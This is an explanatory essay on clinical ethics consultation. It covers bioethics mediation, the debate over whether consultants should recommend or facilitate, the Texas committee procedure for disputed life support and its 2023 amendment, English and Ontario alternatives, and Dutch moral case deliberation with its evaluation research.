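The mediator first meets the care team to hear their assessment. She then sits down with Mrs D and three of the staff, explains that she works for the hospital, and says her job is to make sure everyone is heard. She tells Mrs D that her husband will probably die within a day or two, and learns that Mrs D has no surviving children and few close friends. Mrs D asks for her rabbi. She then agrees that her husband would not want invasive treatment, and chooses care aimed only at his comfort.

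The mediator aims for a "principled resolution", which Dubler and Liebman define as a consensus on a plan that stays within accepted ethical principles, law and moral rules and makes the next steps clear. Dubler (2011), in *A "Principled Resolution"*, treats the idea as the foundation of bioethics mediation. If Mrs D had worn the staff down until they agreed to continue full treatment, everyone in the room would have agreed, but the resolution would not have been principled because Mr D had already refused that treatment. Dubler and Liebman also hold that some disputes are unsuitable for mediation because settled rules decide them. In a passage that a reviewer quotes in Health Progress, they count it as a success when the mediator recognises this.

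Hospital mediation also differs from legal mediation in other ways. A legal mediator usually works for neither side, whereas a bioethics mediator generally works for the hospital and will deal with the same doctors again. The person with most at stake is often too ill to attend. Parties to a legal dispute can walk away without a deal, but those in a hospital cannot agree to disagree, because Mr D will either have the treatment or not. The bioethics mediator also supplies information and enforces norms, but she does not rule on whose account of the facts is true. That could be dangerous in a case like Mr Adler's, where the decisive facts were a form in the family doctor's files and a conversation that only Ruth had heard.

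*Conflict Resolution in the Clinical Setting* (2015) calls bioethics mediation a "curious amalgam" of a consultant who recommends and a mediator who seeks consensus, and finds the combination problematic. The description seems right, but it fits ethics facilitation nearly as well. Dubler herself says that many good consultants were already mediating by instinct. The two differ mainly in emphasis. A facilitator may finish with an analysis and a recommendation, while a mediator tries to finish with a plan that the parties accept as their own.

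Autumn Fiester, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wants mediation to replace ordinary consultation. *Bioethics Mediation & the End of Clinical Ethics As We Know It* (Fiester, 2014) defends mediation as the only ethically justifiable way to resolve conflicts of values in a pluralistic society. In *Mediation offers strategy for ethical conflicts*, she asked who is to say that a committee's values are more valid than the family's when it recommends one option. Other critics add that a recommendation marks one side as the loser, and that the two sides may have to go on caring for the same patient.

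Antommaria reaches a similar conclusion about children in *Alternative Dispute Resolution and Pediatric Clinical Ethics Consultation*. Doctors and parents are supposed to act in a child's best interests, but that standard is often too indeterminate to identify one option, and ethicists have no special ability to choose among the options it leaves open.

Fiester's question also applies to the mediator. A mediator who refuses to let Mrs D and the staff agree on more machines has judged that her husband's earlier statement outweighs her present wishes. Fiester accepts that mediators should honour families' values only "within certain limits". Someone has to set those limits, so mediation does not remove the problem of the ethicist's authority, which now lies in deciding which options are acceptable instead of choosing one.

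### What entitles a consultant to set the limits

The usual answer is that the consultant reports limits that professional bodies, courts, hospitals and bioethicists have already agreed on. Shea lists ten norms that secular bioethics treats as settled. One is that a patient with capacity may refuse any treatment for any reason, so long as the refusal does not endanger others. Another is that withdrawing a treatment is ethically no different from never starting it. A third is that doctors need not provide futile treatment. Each has opponents who object on considered moral or religious grounds.

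Mark Aulisio and Robert Arnold, two of the main writers of ASBH's standards, accept that people will go on disagreeing about such things. In passages that Shea quotes, they hold that moral truth should not be the goal of a consultation. If a Jehovah's Witness refuses a blood transfusion, the consultant does not need to know whether the patient's beliefs are true, because the patient has the right to act on them even if they are false. They think the question is usually who may decide, and that in a liberal democracy the answer comes from political values and law.

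This works well where the consensus is clear, but consultants cannot look most of it up in one place. Brummett and Watson (2022), in *An Argument for Standardized Ethical Directives for Secular Healthcare Services*, find that the closest thing to a citable national consensus is the set of 22 reference works that the exam for certifying consultants is based on. They call the set unwieldy, repetitive and sometimes inconsistent on important issues. Turner, Brummett and Salter, in *On What Grounds?* (2025), report that nobody had studied which references consultants use in practice before their own small online survey.

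Brummett and Watson propose a short national document, the Standardized Ethical Guidelines for Secular Health Care Services. They take the Catholic directives as their model, with qualifications. A family could read the guidelines before the meeting and check whether the consultant was applying them correctly. Their authority would depend on who wrote them and how many people had a say. The precedent is not encouraging, since only about 60 of ASBH's roughly 1,600 members commented on the draft of its 2011 standards. A written list would also make a disputed norm look more settled than it is.

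A deeper problem with consensus is that it can be wrong. In 1975 the American Medical Association regarded removing Karen Quinlan's respirator as euthanasia. A consultant who let the profession set the limits of acceptable choices that year would have told Quinlan's parents that their request was unacceptable. In a milder example, ASBH's 2011 edition describes the rule that doctors should tell patients about errors that seriously harmed them as "relatively newly established". A consultant who insisted on disclosure a generation earlier would have been right, but she could not have cited the prevailing standard in her defense.

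The philosopher David Adams, whom Shea quotes, argues that ASBH's consultant is an expert in what people say is moral, when she ought to be an expert in reasoning about what is moral. He thinks that people who disagree over whether deep sedation amounts to euthanasia want to know whether it does, not what the hospital's policy says.

Skill in argument helps a consultant. If a doctor would have been content never to start a ventilator but refuses to remove it, she can ask him why, and he may find that he has no reason he can defend. But she cannot argue people out of premises they hold firmly and consistently. Two careful philosophers may still disagree about whether permanently unconscious life is good for the person living it. Adams himself notes that almost nobody in the field claims that ethicists reliably find true answers.

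The philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt thought that nothing could give a secular consultant moral authority over people who do not share her starting points. On his view, the "ethics" of ethics consultation is only what law and enforceable public policy have established, and violating it is wrong only in that it risks a legal penalty. He wanted consultants to admit this, and he wanted "moral friends", people who share a full moral tradition, to develop their own bioethics. According to the summary of this idea in *Who am I to Say?* (Frush and Curlin, 2026), a Catholic patient would do best with a Catholic doctor and a Catholic consultant.

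Engelhardt's solution might suit a patient whose whole family belongs to one faith, but it would do little for Betty, the stroke patient whose two daughters disagreed about her treatment. His demand for candour is easier to accept, and consultants could meet it without giving up facilitation.

### The case for saying what is right

Some people who call an ethicist want to know the right thing to do, and Shea argues that facilitators fail them. He imagines a physician whose patient has capacity and refuses life support in order to die. The physician's religious tradition holds that intending one's own death is wrong, and she fears that she would be cooperating in a wrong. A facilitator can tell her that the patient is entitled to refuse. That settles what will happen to the patient, but not whether the physician would be wrong to take part. Shea suggests that if ethicists will not discuss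 such questions, the profession should perhaps drop the word "ethics" and call them values counsellors or conflict mediators.

He wants ethicists to take up moral questions openly as advisers and, in some cases, to say what they believe and try to persuade, but not to make the decisions. A consultant who makes a recommendation can still leave the choice to others, so it is unfair to call her authoritarian.

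Frush and Curlin make the fullest recent case for this kind of directive counsel. They point out that a good doctor recommends the treatment she thinks will serve the patient's health, rather than just listing the options. The patient remains free to refuse. They want consultants to do the same, giving their reasons, presenting the counter-arguments fairly and admitting that reasonable people may disagree.

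Frush and Curlin also doubt the motives behind the present restraint. Following the sociologist John Evans, they describe how bioethicists won recognition in a divided society by promising to keep their own values out of their advice. They think nobody can keep that promise, and that pretending to makes consultants less candid.

The comparison with doctors shows that advice need not take a decision away from anyone, but it is less helpful about what to advise. Frush and Curlin want consultants to aim their advice at the patient's health, but in hard cases the dispute is often over how far to pursue health and what to sacrifice for it. The dying woman in ASBH's example and her family disagree about this, and Frush and Curlin grant that people reasonably differ on it. Two conscientious consultants could therefore give her opposite advice, and which advice she received would depend on who was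 on duty.

Something similar can happen under facilitation, though less visibly, when the consultant's opinions affect whom she calls on first or which worry she takes up. The family can at least answer an opinion she states openly, which is a good reason to let consultants say what they think when asked, as in Aachen, where facilitation comes first. But physicians requested 81 percent of the Aachen consultations, and staff sought recommendations much more readily than relatives did. A family may well see a consultant who gives a recommendation at the doctor's request as a second professional taking the doctor's side.

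### Whether anyone can draw the range neutrally

Evan DeRenzo, a clinical ethicist, once called the idea of a single "most ethically justifiable solution" an insult to the citizens of a pluralistic society. She thought consultants should identify the range of permissible choices and help people choose within it. Shea replies that the same objection applies to the range, because anyone who sincerely believes an excluded option is right has as much cause to feel insulted.

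He gives the case of a patient whom doctors expect never to regain consciousness. The family wants treatment to continue because they believe that life is good in itself. The hospital's policy classes life support for such patients as inappropriate, so the consultant reports that the doctor may withdraw it. She has not said which option is best, but the range of options she gives leaves out the one the family wants, which for them amounts to a decision against them.

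A defender of facilitation can correctly answer that a range of options still excludes fewer people than a single recommendation does. This is an advantage in cases like Mr Adler's, where the family could accept any of several trials. It matters less in bitter disputes, because these often arise when someone wants what the norms forbid.

Aulisio and Arnold's appeal to politics does not make the range neutral either. The philosopher Christopher Meyers points out that their position rests on a firm moral commitment to autonomy. In the dying woman's case, the consultant may strengthen the patient's authority because law and community values put the individual first. But if her family makes serious decisions together, her relatives might see their insistence as a duty and the consultant as the one applying pressure.

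"Impartial" is a more accurate word for the facilitator than "neutral." A referee favors neither team but does not debate the rules during the match. Similarly, a consultant can hold the doctor and the family to the same norms and tell either of them when a wish violates those norms. But she cannot claim to have no view about the norms, since her job is to apply them.

An honest consultant will then say where a limit comes from. Shea thinks families who learn that a futility rule is hospital policy will be less likely to mistake it for a moral fact and more willing to challenge it. The consultant in his example could tell the family that the policy allows the doctor to stop treatment and that many thoughtful people share their view of life, and could explain how to contest the decision.

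## When an ethics committee's decision binds

Ruth or the doctor could have rejected the two-week trial that the consultant proposed for Mr Adler, because a consultant only advises. In its draft standards, ASBH keeps two exceptions in which the hospital's full ethics committee may decide the case: when a patient lacks capacity and has nobody to decide for them, and when a patient or surrogate requests treatment that the care team considers potentially inappropriate. ASBH no longer supports using the full committee for ordinary consultations.

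In both kinds of case, it may be unclear who has the right to decide. If a man on a ventilator has no relatives or friends, his doctor would have to both propose a treatment and consent to it for him. A committee at least brings in people who did not make the proposal. In a dispute over potentially inappropriate treatment, the surrogate speaks for the patient and the doctors know the medicine, but the doctors may be relying on their own view of which lives are worth prolonging. If a committee decides against the family, the patient usually dies. Texas has the best-known law giving committees the power to settle these disputes.

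### How the Texas procedure works

Doctors who want to stop treatment against a family's wishes usually give way. Pope (2016), in *Texas Advance Directives Act*, describes clinicians who continue treatment they consider inappropriate, or even cruel, because they fear a lawsuit. In the 1990s, Houston's main hospitals tried to address this with a shared nine-step procedure, but it had no legal force, so doctors still feared being sued. In 1997 the legislature passed a bill that drew on the procedure. Governor George W. Bush vetoed it, objecting that it would let a doctor deny life-sustaining treatment to a patient who wanted it. A coalition of at least 24 organisations, from the state hospital association to the anti-abortion group Texas Right to Life, then negotiated further safeguards. Bush signed the result, the Texas Advance Directives Act, in 1999.

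The legislature amended the procedure in 2023. Suppose that Mr Adler is in a Texas hospital today, that his trial has ended without improvement, and that Ruth now wants the ventilator to continue indefinitely. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Procedure if Not Effectuating Directive or Treatment Decision for Certain Patients* (2023), the dispute would go through these steps:

1. **Referral.** The attending physician refuses Ruth's request, and an ethics or medical committee reviews the refusal. The physician may not sit on the committee, and treatment continues during the review.
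2. **Notice.** At least seven days before the meeting, the hospital tells Ruth in writing when it will take place, how the committee works and what it must consider. She receives a statement of her rights and a state list of organisations that may help with a transfer. She may also have her father's records from this admission. The search for another doctor or hospital begins now.
3. **Meeting.** Ruth may bring Daniel, as the patient's adult child, and up to four other people of her choice, including a lawyer or a doctor. She may explain her request and respond to what the staff present. The committee then deliberates without the family or the treating clinicians.
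4. **Written decision.** If the committee agrees with the physician, it gives Ruth its reasons and lists the hospitals that have already refused to take her father.
5. **Waiting period.** Ruth and the hospital have 25 days to find someone willing to treat him.
6. **Withdrawal.** After the 25th day, the hospital may stop the ventilator. It must still relieve his pain and, with some exceptions, continue artificial feeding.

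The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Liability for Failure to Effectuate Directive* protects a doctor or hospital that has followed the procedure from civil and criminal liability and from discipline by the licensing board. Annas and Grodin's statement that no other state followed New Jersey in letting committees confer immunity is therefore too broad. In Texas the immunity comes from following the whole procedure, but the procedure requires the committee's agreement.

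Pope points out that doctors do not have to use the committee procedure. They may refuse treatment without it if they keep the patient alive until the family has had a reasonable chance to move him. They would then have to rely on having met the professional standard of care, and a jury might later find that they had not. The procedure gives them more certainty because they can check each step as they go.

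A committee's agreement binds only the family. It permits the hospital to stop treatment but does not oblige it to.

### How the cases ended

Hospitals did not have to report their use of the procedure before 2023. Pope collects the existing surveys and hospital studies, which all date from the period when families had ten days to find another hospital.

| Hospitals and years | Times used | Hospital stopped treatment | Patient died during the wait | Patient moved elsewhere |
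|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 200 hospitals, 1999–2004 | 256 | 33 | 78 | 30 |
| 16 large hospitals, two to five years each | 65 | 27 | 22 | Not given |
| Memorial Hermann, Houston, 2000–2013 | 34 | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| 202 hospitals, 2007–2012 | 30 | Not given | 10 | 6 |

The rows may overlap. Many of the remaining cases ended because the family agreed to stop. In the first survey, 78 patients were still alive after the ten days, and hospitals went on treating 45 of them against the committee's decision. Perhaps the doctors had second thoughts, or the hospitals did not want the publicity.

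Most disputes never reach a committee. The 16 large hospitals counted 974 disputes and used the procedure in about 7 percent of them. Pope warns that such figures understate the law's influence because of a "shadow effect", in which families who know that the hospital can win may give in early.

In the year before the law, Baylor University Medical Center in Dallas had 14 disputes. Two patients died during the discussions, and the families of the other 12 all agreed to stop treatment. In the first 16 months under the law it had 36 disputes, and 29 families agreed promptly. Baylor's doctors were evidently able to reach agreement without the law. However, disputes became nearly twice as frequent, which may mean that doctors began to pursue cases they would not have pursued before. The figures come from a single hospital whose ethics director, Robert Fine, was one of the law's main authors.

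Recent use is even harder to measure. The Texas Hospital Association's surveys found two uses in 2009, one in 2010 and 21 in 2011. The 2023 amendment made reporting compulsory, and Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) records no cases between September and December 2023. Hospitals have 180 days to report, though, so that first count could have missed some. Later reports still show almost no use, according to Medical Futility Blog's *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026), a post by Pope. He suggests four explanations:

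- Hospitals settle these disputes through better communication.
- Families give in because they expect to lose.
- Doctors give in because the procedure is cumbersome and brings bad publicity.
- Hospitals are failing to report.

Even complete reports would not show whether a family had come to accept a death or had given up, because both are recorded as agreement.

### The due-process objections

Due process is the set of protections a person should have before a body with power over her takes away something important. In 1991, before Texas had its law, the legal scholar Susan Wolf argued that ethics committees owed such protections to patients whose treatment they considered. At the time, many committees discussed patients without their knowledge.

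Pope applies the same idea to Texas, using constitutional standards to measure fairness without claiming that they bind private hospitals. His tests include notice, a neutral decision-maker, criteria, reasons and appeal. The 1999 law required only 48 hours' notice and gave the committee almost no direction on how to work. It let the surrogate attend the meeting but left open whether she could ask questions or bring a lawyer. Other critics, whom Pope cites, complained that Texas gave more protection to tenants facing eviction. In 2015, five critical care societies agreed that a fair process should settle these disputes, since nobody had managed to define futility, but they rejected the Texas process as not fair enough.

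The most serious objection is that most committee members are clinicians from the same hospital as the doctor whose judgement they review. For this reason Robert Truog, a Harvard professor, calls the committee "hardly an impartial tribunal". He fears that it will become a rubber stamp and that families with unpopular beliefs will suffer most. In the 2004 survey, 56 percent of hospitals had a separate committee for these reviews. Half of those committees had five or fewer members, and hardly any included someone from the community.

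Committees usually agreed with the doctor, in more than 70 percent of cases in published studies and in 30 of the 34 cases at Memorial Hermann. That is weak evidence of bias, since doctors probably refer the cases they feel surest about. The conflict of interest is a better reason for concern, because the hospital may be losing money on the patient and employs many of the people who judge whether to continue treatment.

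Sometimes the hospital has more than money at stake. Pope recounts that Kalilah Roberson-Reese went 20 minutes without oxygen at Memorial Hermann after her tracheal tube fell out, which caused serious brain damage. Within days, the hospital began the procedure for ending her treatment. Whatever the medical merits, the committee was judging the case of a patient who had been injured in the hospital's care.

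The search for another hospital is supposed to be an outside check, on the theory that if nobody else will treat the patient, the committee was probably right. But few hospitals will accept a patient after another hospital's committee has ruled against treatment, and those that refuse may do so because of cost or a shortage of beds. Transfers do happen, as in 2011, when the parents of a 14-year-old boy with an inoperable brain tumour found a nearby long-term care hospital five days into the wait.

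### Tinslee Lewis and the 2023 amendment

The objections reached the courts in the case of Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung disease at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. In autumn 2019 her doctors concluded that treatment was causing her pain with no prospect of recovery, and the hospital's committee agreed. Her mother sued before the ten days ran out.

A trial judge declined in January 2020 to order the hospital to continue treatment, but that July a Texas appeals court reversed the decision. It reasoned that Texas had given hospitals a power that belongs to government, so constitutional due process applied, and that the mother could probably show that the procedure had denied due process. The Texas and US Supreme Courts declined to hear the hospital's appeal. The ruling kept Tinslee on treatment until a trial could be held, but it did not strike down the law.

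She went home in April 2022, about two and a half years after the committee's decision. The main dispute was whether the treatment was worth the pain, and her survival does not settle that. But if the hospital had stopped treatment after the tenth day, nobody could have reconsidered the question.

Legislators had tried for years to amend the law. The Texas Medical Association's *'Fighting Our Best'* recounts that in 2022, State Representative Stephanie Klick brought medical groups together with Texas Right to Life and a group for medically fragile children. They met a dozen times, for three to five hours each time, and the amendment took effect in September 2023.

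| | 1999 law | Since September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the meeting | 48 hours | 7 days |
| The family's part | Surrogate may attend | Surrogate may attend, speak, respond and bring others |
| Grounds for the decision | Left to the committee | Five listed considerations, and no judgement on quality of life |
| Reasons | Written explanation | Written explanation, with the medical conditions considered and the hospitals that refused a transfer |
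| Time to find another hospital | 10 days | 25 days |
| Who may not sit on the committee | The attending physician | The attending physician |
| What a court may do under the procedure | Extend the waiting period if a transfer is likely | The same |

The earliest day on which a hospital can stop treatment has therefore moved from about 12 days after notice to about 32, unless the family waives some of the notice. Lunsford (2014), of the Texas Hospital Association, reported that families already received an average of 7.9 days' notice in 2011, so the new notice rule mainly helps families whose hospitals would otherwise give less notice than it requires.

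A new rule about operations makes the extra time more useful. If a tracheostomy (an opening in the windpipe for a breathing tube) or a feeding tube placed through the abdomen would make another hospital more willing to accept a patient, the doctors must perform the operation, provided it is medically suitable and the surrogate consents. The 25 days start after the operation.

The ban on judging quality of life answers an objection that disability advocates and Texas Right to Life had pressed for years. *Surrogate Wars* quotes the latter's spokesperson, who called the committees' decisions "value judgments on whether someone else's life is worth living". The committee must now consider:

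- whether treatment would prolong dying or hasten death
- whether it would cause serious pain that its benefit does not outweigh
- whether it would make other life-threatening problems seriously worse
- whether it fits the prevailing standard of care
- whether it contradicts the patient's clearly documented wishes

The ban has less effect than its wording suggests. A committee cannot decide whether a benefit outweighs pain without some idea of what continued life is worth to the patient. Relying on the standard of care can involve the same judgement. Shea's patient will never regain consciousness, feels no pain and may not be dying, so a committee that wanted to stop his treatment would probably appeal to what doctors ordinarily do. That practice may itself depend on the belief that permanently unconscious life is not worth prolonging.

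The amendment improves notice, hearings and reasons more than neutrality and appeal. The hospital still chooses the panel, and the procedure does not let Ruth ask a judge whether the panel was right. A judge can only give her more time, and only if she shows that another hospital is reasonably likely to accept her father.

### Bedside decisions, courts and tribunals

Defenders of the law compare it with what would happen without it. Fine and the lawyer Thomas Mayo, two of the law's main authors, presented it in *Resolution of futility by due process* (2003) as a way to settle disputes outside court while still giving families a process, but they did not claim that this process matched a trial.

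One alternative is for doctors to decide alone. *US State Statutes Addressing Unilateral Clinician Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment* finds that 49 of 51 statutes explicitly support some refusals by clinicians to start or continue life-sustaining treatment. Of the 32 that allow refusal for medical reasons, only 18 require clinicians to tell the patient or surrogate. Families who go through the committee process in Texas get much more than notice of the refusal.

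But families in other states may have more power in practice than the statutes give them. Most of the 32 statutes refer to "medical standards", and a doctor cannot be sure that a court will agree with her about what those standards allow. According to Pope, such doubts lead doctors to give in. If he is right, families in other states often have something close to a veto, which the Texas law replaces with a hearing.

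The other option is to go to court, which takes time and money and makes a private matter public. Pope adds in *Procedural Due Process and Intramural Hospital Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* that US courts in these disputes typically order treatment to continue until a full hearing, and that the patient often dies before then. The family has then in effect won without a judge deciding the case.

In England, judges decide the cases that families and doctors cannot settle. Doctors there do not have to give treatment they think is clinically wrong, but if a serious dispute over ending life support persists, the hospital is expected to apply to a court. The judge hears both sides, questions expert witnesses and decides what is in the patient's best interests. In a 2013 case about an adult, the UK Supreme Court held that those interests include what the patient himself would have thought worthwhile.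 English judges therefore openly consider quality of life, a subject Texas committees must avoid, and try to see it from the patient's side.

The case of Charlie Gard, a baby with a rare genetic disease, shows the drawbacks of taking such disputes to court. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for an experimental treatment. In April 2017 a High Court judge ruled that this was not in his interests and that his London hospital could stop ventilation. The parents appealed through the English courts and to the European Court of Human Rights, and lost each time. He died in late July amid worldwide publicity, after more than three further months of treatment that the first judge had thought should end.

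An English judge can also overrule the hospital. In 2019 the High Court refused to let another London hospital stop ventilating Tafida Raqeeb, a five-year-old with a severe brain injury, and her parents took her to a hospital in Italy. A Texas committee could have reached the same conclusion, but if it had agreed with the hospital, the Texas procedure would not have let her parents ask a judge to reconsider the decision.

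Ontario has an arrangement between the two. Doctors there need consent to withdraw life support, as the Supreme Court of Canada confirmed in 2013. If they think a surrogate is refusing on improper grounds, they can apply to the Consent and Capacity Board, an independent tribunal that must begin its hearing within a week. Unlike a Texas committee, which reviews the doctor's decision, the board reviews whether the surrogate is following the patient's known wishes or, if there are none, the patient's best interests.

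The Ontario board weakens the argument that only a hospital's own committee can act quickly enough. Pope estimates from the 2012 survey that Texas hospitals together used their procedure about 15 times a year. Even if the true figure were several times higher, one outside panel could hear every case.

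## Moral case deliberation and other European forms of ethics support

Moral case deliberation is a structured group conversation in which staff examine a moral question from their own practice, led by a trained facilitator. Dutch ethicists developed it, and it is the usual form of ethics support in the Netherlands. Norwegian institutions run much the same thing in ethics reflection groups, and Swedish ones in ethics rounds. Ethicists in northern Europe often don't rule on a case, as a Texas committee can, or recommend a course of action, as an American consultant can.

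A session usually takes 45 to 90 minutes. The facilitator gives no advice on the case because the method assumes that the participants already have the moral wisdom they need, as de Snoo-Trimp, de Vet and colleagues (2020) explain in *Moral competence, moral teamwork and moral action*. In *Bioethics education in clinical settings*, Stolper, Molewijk and Widdershoven (2016) trace this idea to Socrates, who compared himself to a midwife. They hold that people know a good deal about right and wrong from experience, and that good questions help them say what they know and test it.

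US ethics facilitation also leaves the decision to others, but the consultant rules out options that prevailing norms forbid. In moral case deliberation, anyone may bring up a law, a professional code or an ethical theory, and the group then questions it along with everything else. Stolper and colleagues do not treat such norms as the final test of whether a judgement is sound.

### The dilemma method

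The dilemma method, one of the best-known ways to run a session, has ten steps. Stolper and colleagues follow one session through all of them. It concerned Harry, a 56-year-old man with an intellectual disability who lived in sheltered housing. Staff involved in his care met with three of his relatives in the living room of one of the houses, and a member of the institution's ethics committee facilitated. Because of his disability, Harry did not attend.

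The facilitator began by explaining the method and asking what the group wanted from the meeting. A group that wants a decision has to keep time for one at the end, which it could otherwise spend understanding its disagreements. This group wanted to understand the problem and find a way to deal with it.

Marian, Harry's personal supervisor, then presented the case. Harry had moved a year earlier because his old home needed renovation, and someone had promised him that he would return. In the new place he worked in the garden, helped other people and was well liked. In his old village he had had little to do, and people had often made fun of him. But he kept asking when he could go back. The facilitator asked Marian for the "moment of heat", when she had felt the problem most strongly. It had come three days before, when Harry stopped her in the garden to ask about the renovation, which was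 nearly finished, and she did not know what to tell him.

In the third step, the presenter turns her unease into a moral question and then into two mutually exclusive actions. Marian asked whether the staff had to keep the promise made to Harry. She could let him move back or keep him where he was. She also had to name the harm each action would do. If he moved back, he would have less chance to help people and might be mocked again. If he stayed, she would be refusing his wish, and he would keep repeating it.

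The others asked questions until they could imagine themselves in her position. They wanted to know how firm Harry's wish was and whether his old housemates would be returning too. Then the facilitator drew up a chart of everyone with a stake. The group wrote down each person's values (what mattered to them) and norms (the rules of action that followed). Marian valued honesty, so she should tell Harry when the renovation was finished. The relatives valued protection, so they had to keep him out of trouble. The group listed Harry's value as "independency" and his norm as that he must take part in decisions about where he lives.

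In the sixth step, participants look for ways around the dilemma without yet asking whether they are practical. The group suggested that Harry might live with his family or go back for a month's trial, or that staff might stop discussing the subject.

Everyone then wrote an answer alone, in a fixed form. This probably makes it harder for junior staff to wait for the team leader's answer and agree with it. Two of the answers follow.

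| | Carleen, physiotherapist | John, caregiver |
|---|---|---|
| I choose | Harry moves back | Harry stays |
| Because of | His self-determination | His happiness, and my duty to make clients happy |
| Despite | His happiness | Breaking a promise and hurting his trust |
| I would limit the damage by | Giving more support and going with him to meetings in the village | Admitting that we can't keep the promise, and going with him to the garden fair |
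| For this I need | The family's agreement and money for more staff | The whole team to choose the same option |

The third and fourth rows most distinguish the method from a consultant's analysis. Stolper and colleagues hold that in a real dilemma every choice loses something of value, and that the person who chooses should name the loss and try to repair it. A consultant's note explains why the rejected options were unjustifiable, whereas John admits that staying wrongs Harry in one respect and asks what the staff owe him for it.

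In the eighth step the group compared the answers. Most people, including all the relatives, wanted Harry to stay. The facilitator asked Carleen what she meant by self-determination, and she said that people should be able to make choices even when these seem wrong. John then suggested that Harry persisted more because he believed people should keep their promises than because he wanted to choose his own home. Others recognised this. The group concluded that trustworthiness was the value in conflict with Harry's happiness, and that respecting him meant taking the promise seriously, which did not have to mean moving him.

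So Harry stayed. The team leader proposed that the caregiver who had made the promise explain to him that it had been premature, and the group agreed to meet again if that did not work. In the final step, a review of the session, the relatives said they were satisfied because people had taken their worries seriously.

### Socratic dialogue

Some Dutch groups use Socratic dialogue instead. It usually starts from a general question, which the participants examine through an example from their own experience. They say what they judge to be right in the example and work back to the reasons for that judgement. Schildmann, Nadolny and colleagues (2019), in *Do we understand the intervention?*, describe a session in which the group similarly steps back from its judgement on a case until it can formulate "a philosophical insight".

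A Socratic dialogue could have started by asking when one may break a promise, using Marian's conversation in the garden as the example. The group might have ended with a better understanding of promises, but Marian would still have had to work out what to say to Harry. The dilemma method seems better when someone has to act soon, and Socratic dialogue seems better when a team keeps using a word such as "respect" without agreeing on what it means.

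### The absent patient and the missing answer

The turning point in Harry's case was a caregiver's claim, made in his absence, about what he meant. The claim may have been right, but Harry could hold a conversation about the renovation, so somebody could have asked him whether he missed the old house or only wanted people to keep their word. A month's trial would also have tested the claim, and Stolper and colleagues do not say why the group passed over that idea. Nor does anyone in their account ask whether Harry had the capacity to choose where he lived, which a US consultant would have asked early on.

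Supporters of the method have replies to this criticism. Stolper and colleagues want the facilitator to question how well the group has represented an absent person, and they suggest checking with that person afterwards, especially when the answer depends on that person's view. Patients and relatives can also take part, though *Navigating Ethical Challenges in CAR-T Treatment*, a study of staff who give a cell therapy for cancer, describes this as occasional. Many sessions review a past decision to address doubts that still trouble staff, and patients have less need to attend those.

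These replies are good for a session meant to help staff think, but weaker for one that settles where a man will live. A group that decides something for a particular patient is doing the work of a consultation, and there is no obvious reason why the patient should get less notice or less of a hearing because the meeting has a different name. The staff of Mr Adler's intensive care unit could have deliberated carefully and still not learned about the form that named Ruth.

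The other common complaint is that a session may end without an answer. This is partly by design. Spronk, Stolper and Widdershoven (2017), in *Tragedy in moral case deliberation*, say that the main aim is to broaden perspectives together, not to find a solution, and Stolper and colleagues accept a conclusion in which people still disagree. But Haan, van Gurp and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of moral case deliberation in healthcare settings*, found studies in which participants who wanted concrete solutions were disappointed and frustrated, and one in which indecision and the many perspectives left some participants feeling more burdened.

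However, other participants in the same body of research felt relieved that they could discuss a dilemma without having to resolve it. A group that needs a decision can also say so at the start, as Harry's did. Someone remains responsible for the patient whatever the group concludes, so even an unresolved session gives a doctor or supervisor arguments to consider, though that is little help to a doctor who must decide tonight and wants to know whether one of her options is forbidden.

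That doctor's situation points to a difficulty that gets less attention in the literature on the method. One suggestion in Harry's case was to stop raising the subject with him. Suppose the group had agreed to do that and to avoid his questions until he gave up. The facilitator could have asked critical questions, mentioned the relevant rules or suggested an outside expert. Under ASBH's standards, she would have had to say that the plan was unacceptable. In moral case deliberation, the facilitator's role carries no clear authority to do so, though one hopes that a good facilitator would step out of the role and say it anyway.

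### What participants say about it

Several European researchers have tried to measure what moral case deliberation achieves. Their main tool is the Euro-MCD, a questionnaire that lists 26 possible outcomes, such as "More open communication among co-workers", and asks people how important each one is to them and how far they have experienced it. Svantesson, Karlsson and colleagues built it with a panel of 13 ethicists and researchers and tried out the wording on 73 care providers (*Outcomes of Moral Case Deliberation*, 2014).

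De Snoo-Trimp, Molewijk and colleagues (2020) ran the largest test of the importance question, reported in *Field-Testing the Euro-MCD Instrument*. They recruited staff in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands whose institutions planned monthly sessions. Before the first session, 756 people filled in the questionnaire; 443 did so after four sessions and 247 after eight. The table shows the share who called each outcome "quite" or "very" important.

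| Outcome | Before | After four or eight sessions |
|---|---|---|
| More open communication among co-workers | 96% | 91% |
| Better mutual understanding of reasoning and acting | 94% | 88% |
| Deciding on concrete actions | 92% | 82% |
| Consensus on how to manage the situation | 88% | 81% |
| Listening more seriously to others' opinions | 79% | 84% |
| Better understanding of ethical theories | 76% | 69% |

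Participants gave their highest ratings to outcomes related to working together, both before and after the sessions. Ratings for consensus and concrete action fell, while the rating for listening rose, as one would expect if people arrived wanting solutions and came to want something else. But de Snoo-Trimp and colleagues consider the changes too small to matter, and in many cases different people answered before and after. Those who stopped attending may also have been the ones who valued the sessions least.

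These figures show which outcomes people want, not which ones they experienced. Almost every outcome scored so high that the question could not separate the important ones from the rest, and the team dropped the question when it cut the questionnaire to 15 items. In a companion survey about outcomes that participants had experienced, better collaboration again ranked near the top, along with changes in moral attitude and in the ability to reflect on moral questions.

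Haan and colleagues reviewed 25 studies published up to mid-2016, 21 of them European. Staff said they understood their colleagues better, felt less alone with their doubts and spoke up more, and nurses in particular felt taken seriously. There was little evidence about patients. Most of the evidence came from staff reports about themselves, and in some studies the researcher had also led the sessions, which makes polite answers likely. Participants were often volunteers. Haan and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies.

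Self-report is the right evidence for some outcomes, such as whether a nurse feels less alone after a session. It is weaker evidence of whether she now listens more, and weaker still of whether her patients are better off. Haan and colleagues' review includes two Swedish studies by the same researchers. In one, psychiatric staff said in interviews that they appreciated their ethics rounds. The other compared psychiatric outpatient clinics that held rounds with a control group and found no significant improvement in the ethical climate, meaning how staff rated their workplace's handling of moral questions.

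Some of the evidence doesn't rely on participants' self-reports. In a Norwegian study of community care, colleagues outside the groups noticed that participants were treating patients with more respect. In a Swiss neonatal unit that introduced structured deliberation, dying infants spent less time in futile intensive care than those in a comparison group. The researchers interpreted this as less suffering, which is plausible but assumes that staff correctly judged which infants could not survive.

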